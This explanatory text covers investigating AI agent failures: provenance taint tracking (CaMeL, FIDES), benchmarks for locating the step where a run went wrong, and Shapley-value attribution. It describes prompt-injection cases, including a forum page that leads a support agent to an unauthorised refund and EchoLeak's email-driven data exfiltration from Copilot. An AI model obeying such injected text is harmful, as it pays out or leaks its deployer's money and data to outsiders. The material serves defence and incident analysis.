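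Chen and colleagues kept the wording the same, so their experiment shows only that roles matter when style is held constant. This does not necessarily contradict Ye and colleagues, who found that style outweighs the role tag. The two studies also measured different behaviour.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this kind of experiment a provenance swap. The shop could run one by presenting the injected sentence, word for word, as a search result in one arm and as a user message in the other. If refunds were much more common in the second arm, scaffolding that pastes search results into user messages would be part of the cause. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) gives a reason to expect this effect, which is that training teaches models to give more influence to text with a privileged tag. A rerun of an incident therefore has to restore each message's role as well as its words.

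### Taint tracking from the forum page to the refund

A role describes the channel through which a text arrived, while a provenance label records who supplied it. Taint tracking carries these labels forward in four steps:

1. Label each input as it enters the system, according to who could have written it and whether the deployer trusts them.
2. When software combines several values, give the result the labels of all of them.
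3. Treat the model the same way, so that its output carries the labels of everything in its context.
4. Before each tool call, check the labels on the call and its arguments against a policy, and record the labels and the decision.

Costa and colleagues write the combining operation as $\sqcup$. If the labels are sets of possible writers, it is a union:

$$\{\text{shop}\} \sqcup \{\text{customer}\} \sqcup \{\text{public}\} = \{\text{shop}, \text{customer}, \text{public}\}$$

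If there are only two labels, trusted and untrusted, the combined data is untrusted if any part is. A separate confidentiality label lists who may read the data. The label for the combined data is the intersection of the parts' lists, because only someone who may read every part may read the whole.

For the espresso machine, the labels would develop like this:

| Text or value | Who could have influenced it | Label |
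|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop | Trusted |
| Customer's message | The customer | Trusted |
| Order record, including the $400 | The shop | Trusted |
| Forum page | Anyone | Untrusted |
| The whole context | The shop, the customer, anyone | Untrusted |
| Refund call, including the $400 | The shop, the customer, anyone | Untrusted |

The $400 starts out trusted but ends up marked untrusted because the tracker can't detect that the model copied it unchanged. A policy that allows refunds only from trusted contexts would block the call, and the record would show that the forum page was the only untrusted item in the context.

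This depends on which pages the shop puts in its index and how it labels them. Somebody copied the forum page into the index in the spring. If the index labels all its pages as the shop's, the forum page counts as trusted, the refund goes through, and nothing in the record looks wrong. The label has to be based on where the page was first published. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly suggests that agents that browse the web could label text by the site it came from.

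The shop also has to decide how far to trust its customers. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are trusted, which suits an assistant that works for its user. But a support agent deals with the public and pays out the shop's money. If the shop labels customers' messages untrusted, the same policy blocks every refund request until staff approve it.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model sees only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A second model reads the untrusted data, for example to summarise it, but can't call tools. Other software runs the program, tracks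 which values depend on which, and checks a policy before every tool call.

Untrusted text can't add a step to this program, but it can determine which branch runs. For the espresso machine, the program might look up the order, search the help documents, ask the second model whether the rules allow a refund, and pay the amount in the order record if the answer is yes. The forum page could lead the second model to answer yes. The refund call would still have been in the plan from the start, and both of its arguments would still have come from the shop's own records.

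A tracker that follows only values would label that refund trusted. *SPA* (2026), a later system that also plans first, includes the conditions too. The label it checks for step $s$ is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}(s) = pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the values that the step uses and $pc$ is the label of the conditions under which it runs. The order number and the amount are trusted, but the condition depends on the forum page, so the refund counts as untrusted.

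CaMeL's program would be its most useful record for an investigator. The first model writes it before the agent reads any documents, so it shows what the trusted instructions alone produced. If the program contains no refund call, the agent could not have issued the refund by following it. If it contains one, the investigator can focus on how the forum page affected the condition.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo extended to teams of agents. In this benchmark, agents do everyday tasks, and some of the data they read contains injected instructions. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent ran it. The researchers had switched off the policies, so the improvement came from the fixed plan alone. They describe the loss of usefulness in earlier single-agent tests as comparatively modest. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which compares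 CaMeL with a formally verified interpreter, reports gaps in CaMeL's defences, so an investigator shouldn't treat a clean CaMeL record as proof.

### FIDES hides what the planner doesn't need

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system whose planner chooses each step after receiving the results of earlier ones. FIDES replaces the untrusted parts of those results with variable names, so the planner might receive an email's date but only a variable name for its body. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without opening it, query an isolated model about its contents, or open it. Opening it adds the text to the planner's context, and the planner's later tool calls then carry the untrusted label. The policy blocks consequential actions that the planner chooses in an untrusted context.

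FIDES can limit the isolated model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that such an answer is unlikely to carry an injection, so a policy may let the planner act on it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of permission an endorsement. An endorsement is reasonable for deciding whether an email contains a meeting request. But when the planner asks whether the rules allow a refund, the yes or no is the whole decision, so the forum page only has to lead the isolated model to answer yes.

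FIDES labels the call and each of its arguments separately, which is more informative than the single label in the table above. If the call is untrusted but its arguments are trusted, a stranger may have influenced the decision to refund, but not the amount. A log of when the planner opened each variable would also show the first step at which untrusted text could have affected the plan.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The columns on the right give the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

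| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, labels and policy | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, labels and policy | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

These counts exclude cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had misclassified, including three for FIDES with its policy. The researchers also marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Their labels were therefore better than a real deployer could expect, since a deployer has to guess which fields an attacker will use.

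Averaged over the four environments, full FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of the failures came from GPT-4o, an old model, confusing the names of variables. With OpenAI's o1, the completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. But a better model won't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

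A decision can be labeled trusted and still be wrong. One banking task required the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o changed the password because one amount was high, without opening the transaction's description. The label was correct because the untrusted description had not influenced the choice. If that choice had caused harm, the investigator could have skipped the description and examined the weights and the prompt.

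### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. Aim Security, which discovered it, showed that an email from an outsider could cause Copilot to retrieve internal data and include it in a request that the outsider could observe. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning that the user didn't have to do anything.

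"Real-world" here means that the flaw was in a real product. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Several layers contributed. The model followed text in an email, retrieval put that email into the same context as internal data, and the scaffolding let the outgoing request through. A plain log would show only that Copilot made the request during an employee's session. Both kinds of label together would also show that an outsider may have influenced the request and that it contained data the outsider had no right to read. A policy could have blocked the request based on either label.

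Customers may not even have the plain log. The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The outgoing request came from the service's own servers, so the customer's browser and security logs might contain no trace of it, and only the provider could have kept a complete record.

### Where labels get lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that labels can disappear when one agent passes work to another. In a team of agents that each ran CaMeL, one agent put text derived from a database into its request to the next. The second agent treated the request as its user's instruction, so it trusted text that the first agent had handled as untrusted. Each agent had followed its own rules, and an investigator who examined them separately would have found nothing wrong.

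The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and passes the labels along with the data. An investigator could then follow a value from the database to the last agent's action. Multi-CaMeL lowered the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.0%, but that difference is too small to be strong evidence, so the demonstrated break is a better argument for it. Usefulness fell modestly with the strongest models.

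Labels can also disappear between sessions. SPA stores them with the saved data, so an investigator could check whether a note the agent used came from a stranger in an earlier session. *AgentLoupe* (2026) labels processes, files and network connections inside the operating system, which lets an investigator trace a changed file back to the model interaction that led to it. Its evaluation consists only of case studies, and nobody has yet measured how often its labels spread too far or go missing.

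*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses an easier method, instructing the model to report the source of every argument when it makes a tool call. This works with a rented model, but the reports are weak evidence because a model that has mistaken a stranger's sentence for the shop's rule will probably repeat the mistake in its report.

Other recent systems try to block fewer legitimate tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a policy based on data provenance on AgentDojo, with the benchmark's built-in defence switched on. Agents completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under this policy, compared with 33.2% under the FIDES policy and 83.7% with the built-in defence alone. The planner in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sees the labels and policies, and chooses between endorsing untrusted data and asking a person. In that paper's tests, existing agents that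 used labels needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human approvals than an agent without them, for the same share of completed tasks. An investigator could use a log of endorsements and approvals to find out who or what let the untrusted text through.

Some exceptions are harder to see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that FIDES was of little use for operating a computer until the planner could read yes-or-no values from the screen. Enough of these values could reveal everything on the screen, so the researchers limited how often the planner could read them. An investigator would need to know about such exceptions before relying on the labels.

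### A label shows possible influence

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes propagating labels through a language model as an unsolved problem. A tracker can't detect which parts of the context shaped the output, so it labels the output as if all of them did. Once the planner has read the forum page, the page's label applies to the refund, the greeting and every later answer in the conversation.

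Such a label proves little. In the refund reruns, all 200 runs with the injected sentence would carry the untrusted label, including the 140 that ended without an unauthorised refund. A harmless forum post about cleaning coffee machines would produce the same label.

Labels are more useful for ruling sources out. If the tracking is complete and includes conditions, and the refund's label doesn't list the public, then no forum page influenced the refund, and the investigator can rule out forum pages without a rerun. If the label does list the public, the investigator knows which passages to test. Removing only the injected sentence then measures its effect. In this case, the rate fell from 30% to zero.

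Cai and colleagues combine the two steps in NeuroTaint, a tool that audits logs after a run. It first reconstructs the paths by which untrusted text could have reached an action, including paths through memory. If the action contains no trace of the text, NeuroTaint removes the suspected source or replaces it with neutral text, then assesses whether the agent would still have taken the action. The investigator gets a suspected source, a path and some evidence of influence.

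NeuroTaint missed 13 real flows and raised 16 false alarms across 400 scenarios. Its F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. But Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the flows their tool looks for, while Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to block actions rather than explain them. The influence check's queries to a language model average only 457 tokens, which is too short to hold most agents' full context, so the check is probably closer to a prediction than to a rerun.

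### Counting incidents by source

When a company counts its labelled incidents by source, the most common source may be the one attacks came through most often rather than the most dangerous one. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's audit of ActBench, 84.9% of successful attacks came through service responses, but nearly the same share of tasks were built to deliver the attack that way.

Missing records would have biased the comparison even without that imbalance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could identify where an agent first encountered the attack in 96.65% of cases for service responses, but in only 69.31% for local files, memory and tool descriptions combined, just below the 70% minimum they had set. They also could not rank the channels under their own rules, which required three classes of channel, because only two remained after they had merged the smaller ones. To compare its own channels, a company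 needs to know how often each one exposed the agent to untrusted instructions, how many incidents followed, and how often its records fail to identify the source.

### Attempts to narrow the labels

One way to get a narrower label is to give the model less input. Costa and colleagues describe a method that estimates which messages influenced a response, generates the response again from those messages alone, and uses only their labels. This is in effect an ablation during normal operation. The narrower label is justified because the other messages were not in the model's input when it generated the new response. In the espresso machine example, the label would probably keep the forum page but drop the pages on delivery times and cleaning.

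*GIF* (2026) keeps the whole context and measures influence instead. It slightly changes the internal representation of each passage and records how much the output probabilities shift. A passage that hardly shifts them gets a low score, and a policy can ignore scores below a threshold. The score is an estimate, as with the context attribution methods that trace outputs to documents, and a passage could score low because another passage has the same effect.

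*APPA* (2026) keeps the cautious labels and makes it easier for an agent to continue after a policy blocks it. This is safer for preventing attacks, since one wrongly cleared passage may be enough for an attacker. An investigator, however, can use narrower labels to decide what to test first, provided the log also keeps the cautious ones. If the first ablations have no effect, the investigator can then test the passages that the narrower labels excluded.

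## Finding the step at which an agent run went wrong

The refund resulted from a single model output, so the investigator knew which context to edit. Agents on longer tasks produce dozens of outputs, each from a different context. Coding agents averaged 61 steps per run in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Testing five layers at each of those steps, with 200 reruns per test, would take 61,000 reruns.

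Rerunning the whole task with one layer changed still works for the system prompt, which is usually the same throughout. It works less well for a document or a tool result, because the new run may take another route and never reach that document or result. For a long run, it is better to look first for the step where the run went wrong, and then test the layers at that step.

An agent run often goes wrong at an earlier step than the one that does the harm. An ordinary program throws an error where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and the effects of an early bad decision may show only many steps later. *Causal Agent Replay* gives the example of a support agent that looks up an order, decides on a refund because of an injected message, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but the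 agent made the decision one step earlier.

The decision that makes a run fail can also look harmless. In one run that Shen and colleagues studied, an agent was fixing a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, and at step 6 it ran a file search that led it to the wrong part of the code. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts when the researchers restarted it from just before that step, and in none of 32 when they restarted it from just after.

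### How well models find the decisive step

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether language models can find the decisive step in a failed agent run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp summarise its definition of this step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. Experts labelled that step in 184 failed runs, and language models then tried to identify it from the transcripts. The best accuracy was about 14%. A random guess would be right about 11% of the time in a nine-step run and 3% in a 29-step run, the average lengths in the benchmark's two sets.

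Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52% of the shorter runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39% of the longer ones. These percentages are based on 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 14%. With only 28 long runs, Opus 4.8's true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

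The same study suggests that small models' internal activations contain more information about where a run went wrong than their answers do. A simple classifier trained on the activations of a Qwen model with seven billion parameters picked the labelled step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the model itself picked it in at most 14% when asked. But the classifier was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may have partly learned where in a run the errors tend to fall.

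### Why scores differ between benchmarks

GPT-4o's step accuracy on TraceElephant was 30% to 33% with the full record, but only 16% when Chen and colleagues showed it just the outputs of each component, all at once. The lower score is close to the 12.5% to 13.5% it scored on Who&When, which also leaves out the inputs, so the completeness of the record probably explains most of the gap between the two benchmarks. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the runs in Who&When, nobody could reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone.

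Scores also depend on whether the model is given the correct answer to the failed task. Accuracy on TraceElephant fell from 30% to 26% without it. The position of the error can matter more. Early planning mistakes leave few signs until a later step fails. In runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of the run and 52% for errors in the last third.

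Who&When and TraceElephant define the step at which a run went wrong differently, so an answer that is correct on one benchmark can be wrong on the other. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through at step 6. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step is step 4, because correcting it would have saved the run. Under TraceElephant's definition, it is step 6, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed.

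*Who&When Pro* (2026) replays successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and injects an error there, so the faulty step is known without relying on anyone's judgement of a finished run. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, it keeps a run only if the injection turned success into failure. The result is 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step, compared with 184 in the original *Who&When*.

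These labels have a better causal basis than an expert's opinion, but some could be wrong. If an agent succeeds only 70% of the time from a given step, 30% of continuations would fail even after a harmless change there, and some of those failures could end up in the data. The benchmark also contains only failures with one planted fault in an otherwise good run, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can diagnose a run that went wrong gradually.

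### Testing a correction by running it

Some methods define the decisive step as the one where a correction would have prevented the failure, but never try the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite AgentLocate, whose judge assesses the recorded run without executing anything. *DoVer* (2025) tests such a judgement by restoring the run at the suspected step, editing the plan or message there, and letting the agents continue to see whether the failure disappears. This requires a system that can save and restore its state mid-run, and adding that to existing systems took considerable engineering work.

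A rescued run doesn't prove that the original step was wrong, because a good enough hint might rescue a run at a step where the agent had made no mistake. *AgenTracer* (2025) is especially prone to this problem because it replaces the agent's actions with guidance from an oracle, which supplies what the agent should have done. An oracle that gives away the answer could rescue almost any run at its first step.

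Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe REFLECT, a 2026 method that inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation and reruns the agent. As controls, it also tries a placebo message and an intervention at the wrong step. If the controls rescue the run as often as the repair does, the repair's success is little evidence that the suspected step caused the failure. The repair ran at temperature 0 and the controls at 0.2, so temperature could also explain a difference in their results. Neither DoVer nor REFLECT reports a replay certificate.

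### Redrawing one step at a time

*Causal Agent Replay* needs neither a hint nor an oracle. For each step $k$, it keeps everything before that step as recorded, has the same model decide again at $k$, and lets the run continue. It does this many times and compares the failure rate with the recorded run, which failed:

$$\tau_k = 1 - P(\text{failure} \mid \text{earlier steps kept, step } k \text{ redrawn})$$

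Suppose the shop's agent had handled the espresso machine complaint in four steps, and the investigator redraws each of them 200 times:

| Step | What the agent did in the incident | Unauthorised refunds after redrawing it | Effect $\tau_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched the help documents | 60 | 70 points |
| 2 | Wrote a plan to refund in full | 64 | 68 points |
| 3 | Called the refund tool | 192 | 4 points |
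| 4 | Wrote a confirmation | 200 | 0 points |

Step 1, the search, has the largest effect because the agent also writes a new plan after a new search, and the new plan usually avoids the refund. Any step before the real decision will look important for the same reason, so the large effect doesn't show that the search caused the refund.

Shah proposes choosing the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which he calls the point of commitment because it is the last step at which a fresh decision still rescues the run. With 20 reruns per step, the 4-point effect at step 3 would almost certainly be indistinguishable from zero, and the rule would correctly choose the plan at step 2. With 200 reruns, the interval around the 4 points excludes zero, and the rule chooses the tool call at step 3. More data can therefore make the answer worse, unless the rule also requires a minimum effect,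 such as 10 points.

Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases. In the relevant case, the middle step of a three-step model determined the outcome, and the rule identified that step. His demonstrations use simulated tools because redrawing a step with the real refund tool would refund real customers.

### Where coding agents lose the task

Shen and colleagues use nearly the same reruns but look for the largest fall in the chance of success. They write $V(h_t)$ for the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history $h_t$ after step $t$, within what remains of its step limit. The loss at that step is

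$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

In the refund table, $V(h_{t-1})$ is the effect in the last column, so the losses are 2, 64, 4 and 0 points. The plan accounts for 64 of the 70 points, and extra reruns would only make that estimate more precise.

The researchers applied this to 47 failed runs of an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests. They restarted the agent eight times from each of a set of points, usually five or ten steps apart. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points from one point to the next, they searched the steps in between and added restarts. Each run took an average of 331 restarts, including some used only to check the answers of the models described next.

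Four OpenAI models read the same runs and marked the first mistake in each. For 66% of their 162 labels, the measured chance of success did not fall at the labelled step, and only seven labels were in the interval where it fell most. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also each marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. These two models agreed exactly on 52 of 57 runs, so agreement between similar judges is weak evidence that they have found the cause.

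The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. They had to find the first mistake, which may not have been the most damaging one. With as few as 16 restarts on either side of a labelled step, a real loss of five points would often have shown up as no loss. The reference is also imprecise, since the full procedure recovered the exact step only 28% of the time in simulations. But of the 95 distinct steps the researchers checked directly, only four showed a loss of 20 points or more, so the judges rarely picked steps that mattered much.

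The measurements were also a better guide than the judges to when to restart a task. Restarting from scratch when the measurements favoured it would have raised expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a judge marked would have lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because this also interrupted runs that would have succeeded. These figures are estimates from the measured curves, but 240 real restarts confirmed that restarting at the measured points worked better than continuing.

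### More than one valid answer

All these methods are meant to identify a single decisive step, but many failures may not have one. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell over several steps and no single step accounted for half of the loss, so the data don't support calling any one of them decisive. It is easier to establish the point after which the agent almost never recovers, and Shen and colleagues found such a point in every run.

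In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) also challenge the idea that a single step causes a failure. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently examined every step of 289 runs, marked those that contributed to the failure, and described what the agent should have done instead. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst thought the agents should have searched the web first and another thought it acceptable to start by writing code, so they blamed different steps. The benchmark keeps all the answers and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them.

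Models did well under this scoring. When In and colleagues sampled several answers from a model, the answers covered many of the experts' choices and gave similar reasons. The researchers conclude that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks mostly because those benchmarks accepted only one answer. That may be right about agreement with people, but it doesn't show that the marked steps caused the failures. A human annotator in the study by Shen and colleagues was much less inclined than the GPT-6 models to find mistakes in successful runs. Even so, the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten steps tested from that person's labels.

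Two experts can also disagree about which step was at fault and both be right. In the four-step refund, one might say the agent should have searched only the shop's own policy pages, and another that it should have ignored the forum page when it wrote the plan. Either correction would have prevented the refund. Under the definition in Who&When, the search is at fault because it came first. Under the redraws, the plan is at fault because a fresh search by the same agent usually finds the forum page again. The results differ because the definition compares the agent with a better one, while the redraws compare it with its own usual behaviour, so the choice of reference matters for steps as much as for layers.

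People agree more when the question is coarser. *Verifying the Verifiers* asked annotators to sort failures on a software benchmark into categories that separate the agent's mistakes from defects in the task. Their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect (Cohen's kappa or a similar measure), and the best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.83. Someone who only needs to know whether the agent or the task was at fault may not need to find the step.

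### From step to layer

A step isn't a layer. Knowing that the agent went wrong when it wrote the plan doesn't show whether the prompt, the forum page or the weights led it to do so. The investigator starts with the full context the model received at step 2, checking for instructions that favour a refund, shortened tool results and anything the scaffolding left out. Each suspect then gets its own test, in which one thing changes at step 2 and the original configuration resumes at step 3:

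| Change at step 2 only | Layer tested | Unauthorised refunds in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None, the step is only redrawn | | 64 |
| Injected sentence removed | Retrieval | 6 |
| Monday's sentence removed | System prompt | 8 |
| Search results marked as untrusted | Scaffolding | 26 |
| Another model writes the plan | Weights | 22 |
| Customer's message reworded | User input | 63 |

The right baseline is the 64 refunds after an unchanged redraw. The recorded run ended in a refund, so if it were the baseline, even rewording the customer's message would seem to prevent 137 refunds out of 200.

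*Causal Agent Replay* has operations for most of these tests. It can replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model. The model switch applies to the chosen step and every later step, so testing the weights at step 2 alone requires switching back at step 3.

Changing the context at one step can understate a layer's effect on the whole run. Six refunds remain when the injected sentence is removed at only one step, because the sentence is back in the context at step 3, where the agent sometimes calls the refund tool despite a cautious plan. Removing the sentence from the whole run would prevent those refunds too. A one-step edit also leaves in place anything the forum page had already influenced, such as an earlier summary.

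Searching over steps can't find a missing check, such as the shop's lack of an approval requirement, because the omission isn't a step in the run and no redraw will select it.

The search also fails when the agent nearly always makes the same mistake. In 28 of the 150 tasks that Shen and colleagues tried, the agent failed all eight initial runs. Redrawing a step in such a run usually produces the same failure, so no step stands out. It is then better to change one layer for the whole run, starting with the weights or the scaffolding, and see whether the agent ever succeeds.

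## When layers act together

Removing one layer at a time showed that both the injected sentence and Monday's line in the system prompt mattered to the refund. It didn't show how much of the failure depended on having both together, or how much the missing approval step added. The investigator has to test different combinations of layers to find that out.

### Eight versions of the refund

Let P stand for Monday's line about not escalating complaints, R for the injected document from the forum, and S for the missing approval step. A letter in the table means the layer is as it was in the incident. Where a letter is absent, the layer has its reference version, which is last week's prompt, the page without the injected sentence, or scaffolding with a staff approval step for each refund. The failure rates are hypothetical and are set higher than in the earlier reruns to make the combined effects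 easier to see.

| Layers as in the incident | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| P | 0.02 |
| R | 0.10 |
| S | 0 |
| P and R | 0.20 |
| P and S | 0.04 |
| R and S | 0.30 |
| P, R and S | 0.80 |

Some bad refunds get through even with the approval step because staff occasionally approve a request without checking the policy. Leaving out the step doesn't cause bad refunds by itself, since the agent has to request them first.

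Two simple ways to test each layer are to remove it from the system involved in the incident or to add it to the reference system.

| Layer | Effect of removing it | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.02 − 0 = 0.02 |
| R | 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76 | 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 |
| S | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Sum | 1.86 | 0.12 |

The effects of removing each layer add up to more than twice the 0.80 failure rate to be explained, while the effects of adding each layer add up to less than a sixth of it. Both columns are correct. Removing a layer shows how much that repair would have helped in the incident, while adding it shows how dangerous the layer is in an otherwise sound system. An engineer who tested only additions would conclude that the shop doesn't need an approval step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about retrieval. If retrieval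 helps only when a summariser shortens its results, removing retrieval from the full system measures its contribution with the summariser present, but doesn't show whether it would help without one.

In real systems, too, the effects measured for individual components can sum to more than the total effect. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a method for improving an agent's scaffolding that raised the average score on a benchmark by 8.4 points, from 72.4 to 80.8. Separately removing the added skills, scripts and prompt components lowered the score by 5.3, 3.7 and 1.5 points respectively, which sums to 10.5. The excess is small and could be run-to-run variation, and *Harness^2* claims only that several components contribute, not that their effects are additive.

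### Measuring the interaction

The interaction between the prompt line and the injected document is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't add up to. With no approval step, it is

$$F(PRS) - F(PS) - F(RS) + F(S) = 0.80 - 0.04 - 0.30 + 0 = 0.46$$

and with the approval step in place, it is

$$F(PR) - F(P) - F(R) + F(\varnothing) = 0.20 - 0.02 - 0.10 + 0 = 0.08$$

where $F$ is the failure rate and $\varnothing$ means that all three layers have their reference versions. With 200 runs for each combination, the margins of error are about 0.09 and 0.07, so the smaller interaction is barely distinguishable from zero. A shop that added an approval step straight after the incident, and only then tested the prompt and the page, could easily conclude that they hardly affect each other.

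The difference between the two results, 0.38, is the three-way interaction, the part of the failure rate that appears only when all three layers are as they were in the incident. It makes up nearly half of the 0.80, and an experiment that varies only two of the layers cannot measure it.

### Dividing the failure with Shapley values

The Shapley value, a layer's average contribution over all orders in which the layers could be added, comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here each order starts from the reference system and switches the layers to their incident versions one after another. Three layers have six orders, and these are the contributions of the prompt line:

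| Order | Failure rate before and after adding P | Contribution of P |
|---|---|---|
| P, R, S | 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 |
| P, S, R | 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 |
| R, P, S | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 |
| S, P, R | 0 to 0.04 | 0.04 |
| R, S, P | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.50 |
| S, R, P | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.50 |

The contributions add up to 1.18, and dividing by six gives about 0.197. The general formula groups the orders by which layers come before layer $i$:

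$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ layers and $T$ is the set of layers already switched to their incident versions. The same calculation gives about 0.367 for the injected document and 0.237 for the missing approval step, so the three values add up to 0.80. With 200 runs for each combination, each value has a margin of error of about 0.03.

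Put more simply, the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the layers involved. The missing approval step has no effect alone. It shares an interaction of 0.02 with the prompt line, one of 0.20 with the document, and the three-way interaction of 0.38 with both. Its Shapley value is therefore $0 + 0.02/2 + 0.20/2 + 0.38/3$, or 0.237. This equal split is part of the method, and the reruns provide no evidence that the layers contributed equally to each interaction.

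### Two documents that can each cause the failure

Suppose instead that the search returned two forum pages, each with an injected instruction to refund in full, and that the failure rate is 0.80 with either page or both. As with redundant lines in a prompt, removing only one page doesn't change the failure rate, so ablating the pages one at a time makes it look as if neither contributes to the failure.

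Adding each page back alone would reveal its effect, unless the refund also requires another condition. Suppose a strict approval step stops every bad refund, so the failure occurs only when that step is missing and at least one of the pages is present. Removing one page from the incident changes nothing because the other remains, and adding one page to the reference system changes nothing because the approval step stops the refund. The investigator finds the cause only by removing both pages together, or by adding one of them while the approval step is missing.

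Shapley values attribute part of the failure to each page, but they can't distinguish redundant causes from jointly necessary ones. The coefficients that context attribution assigns to single passages have the same limitation. Without the strict approval step, each page gets 0.40, and would get the same if the failure required both. The interaction between the pages differs in the two cases. It is $0.80 - 0.80 - 0.80 + 0 = -0.80$ when either page is enough, and +0.80 when the failure requires both.

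### A test with a known answer

*Causal Agent Replay* applies Shapley values to the steps of an agent's run. Shah tested its estimator on a simulated run with a known answer, in which the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The estimator gave these steps 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step about zero. Before rounding, the values added up to 0.909; the correct total was 0.91.

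The total is below 1 because the reference version of a step is a fresh decision by the same agent, which can go wrong again. If each redrawn step went wrong 30% of the time, both would go wrong in 9% of runs, and the expected total would be 0.91. Redrawing one step while keeping the other would prevent 70% of the failures, so the two separate effects would add up to 1.40. The method's single-step estimates also exceeded the true total in Shah's test. *Causal Agent Replay* notes that single-step effects can also be close to zero if the other step is redrawn rather than kept, because the failure is then unlikely anyway.

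For longer runs, the estimator samples possible orders at random and pairs each with its reverse. It reruns a combination each time it comes up, because reusing the earlier failure rate would make the results look more certain than they are. It also follows every order to the end, because the common shortcut of stopping partway can miss an important late step. The simulated test shows that this procedure divides a simple joint failure correctly, but real agents can have many more steps and less regular interactions.

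### Every combination of five components

Few experiments test every combination of an agent's parts. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five instruction blocks, covering tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, and each answer received a score from 0 to 1.

Tool use alone scored 0.284, the best result of the 32. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212. If these losses added up, tool use with both would have scored 0.145, but it scored 0.271. Someone who tested each addition separately would have rejected both, even though together they lowered the score only slightly.

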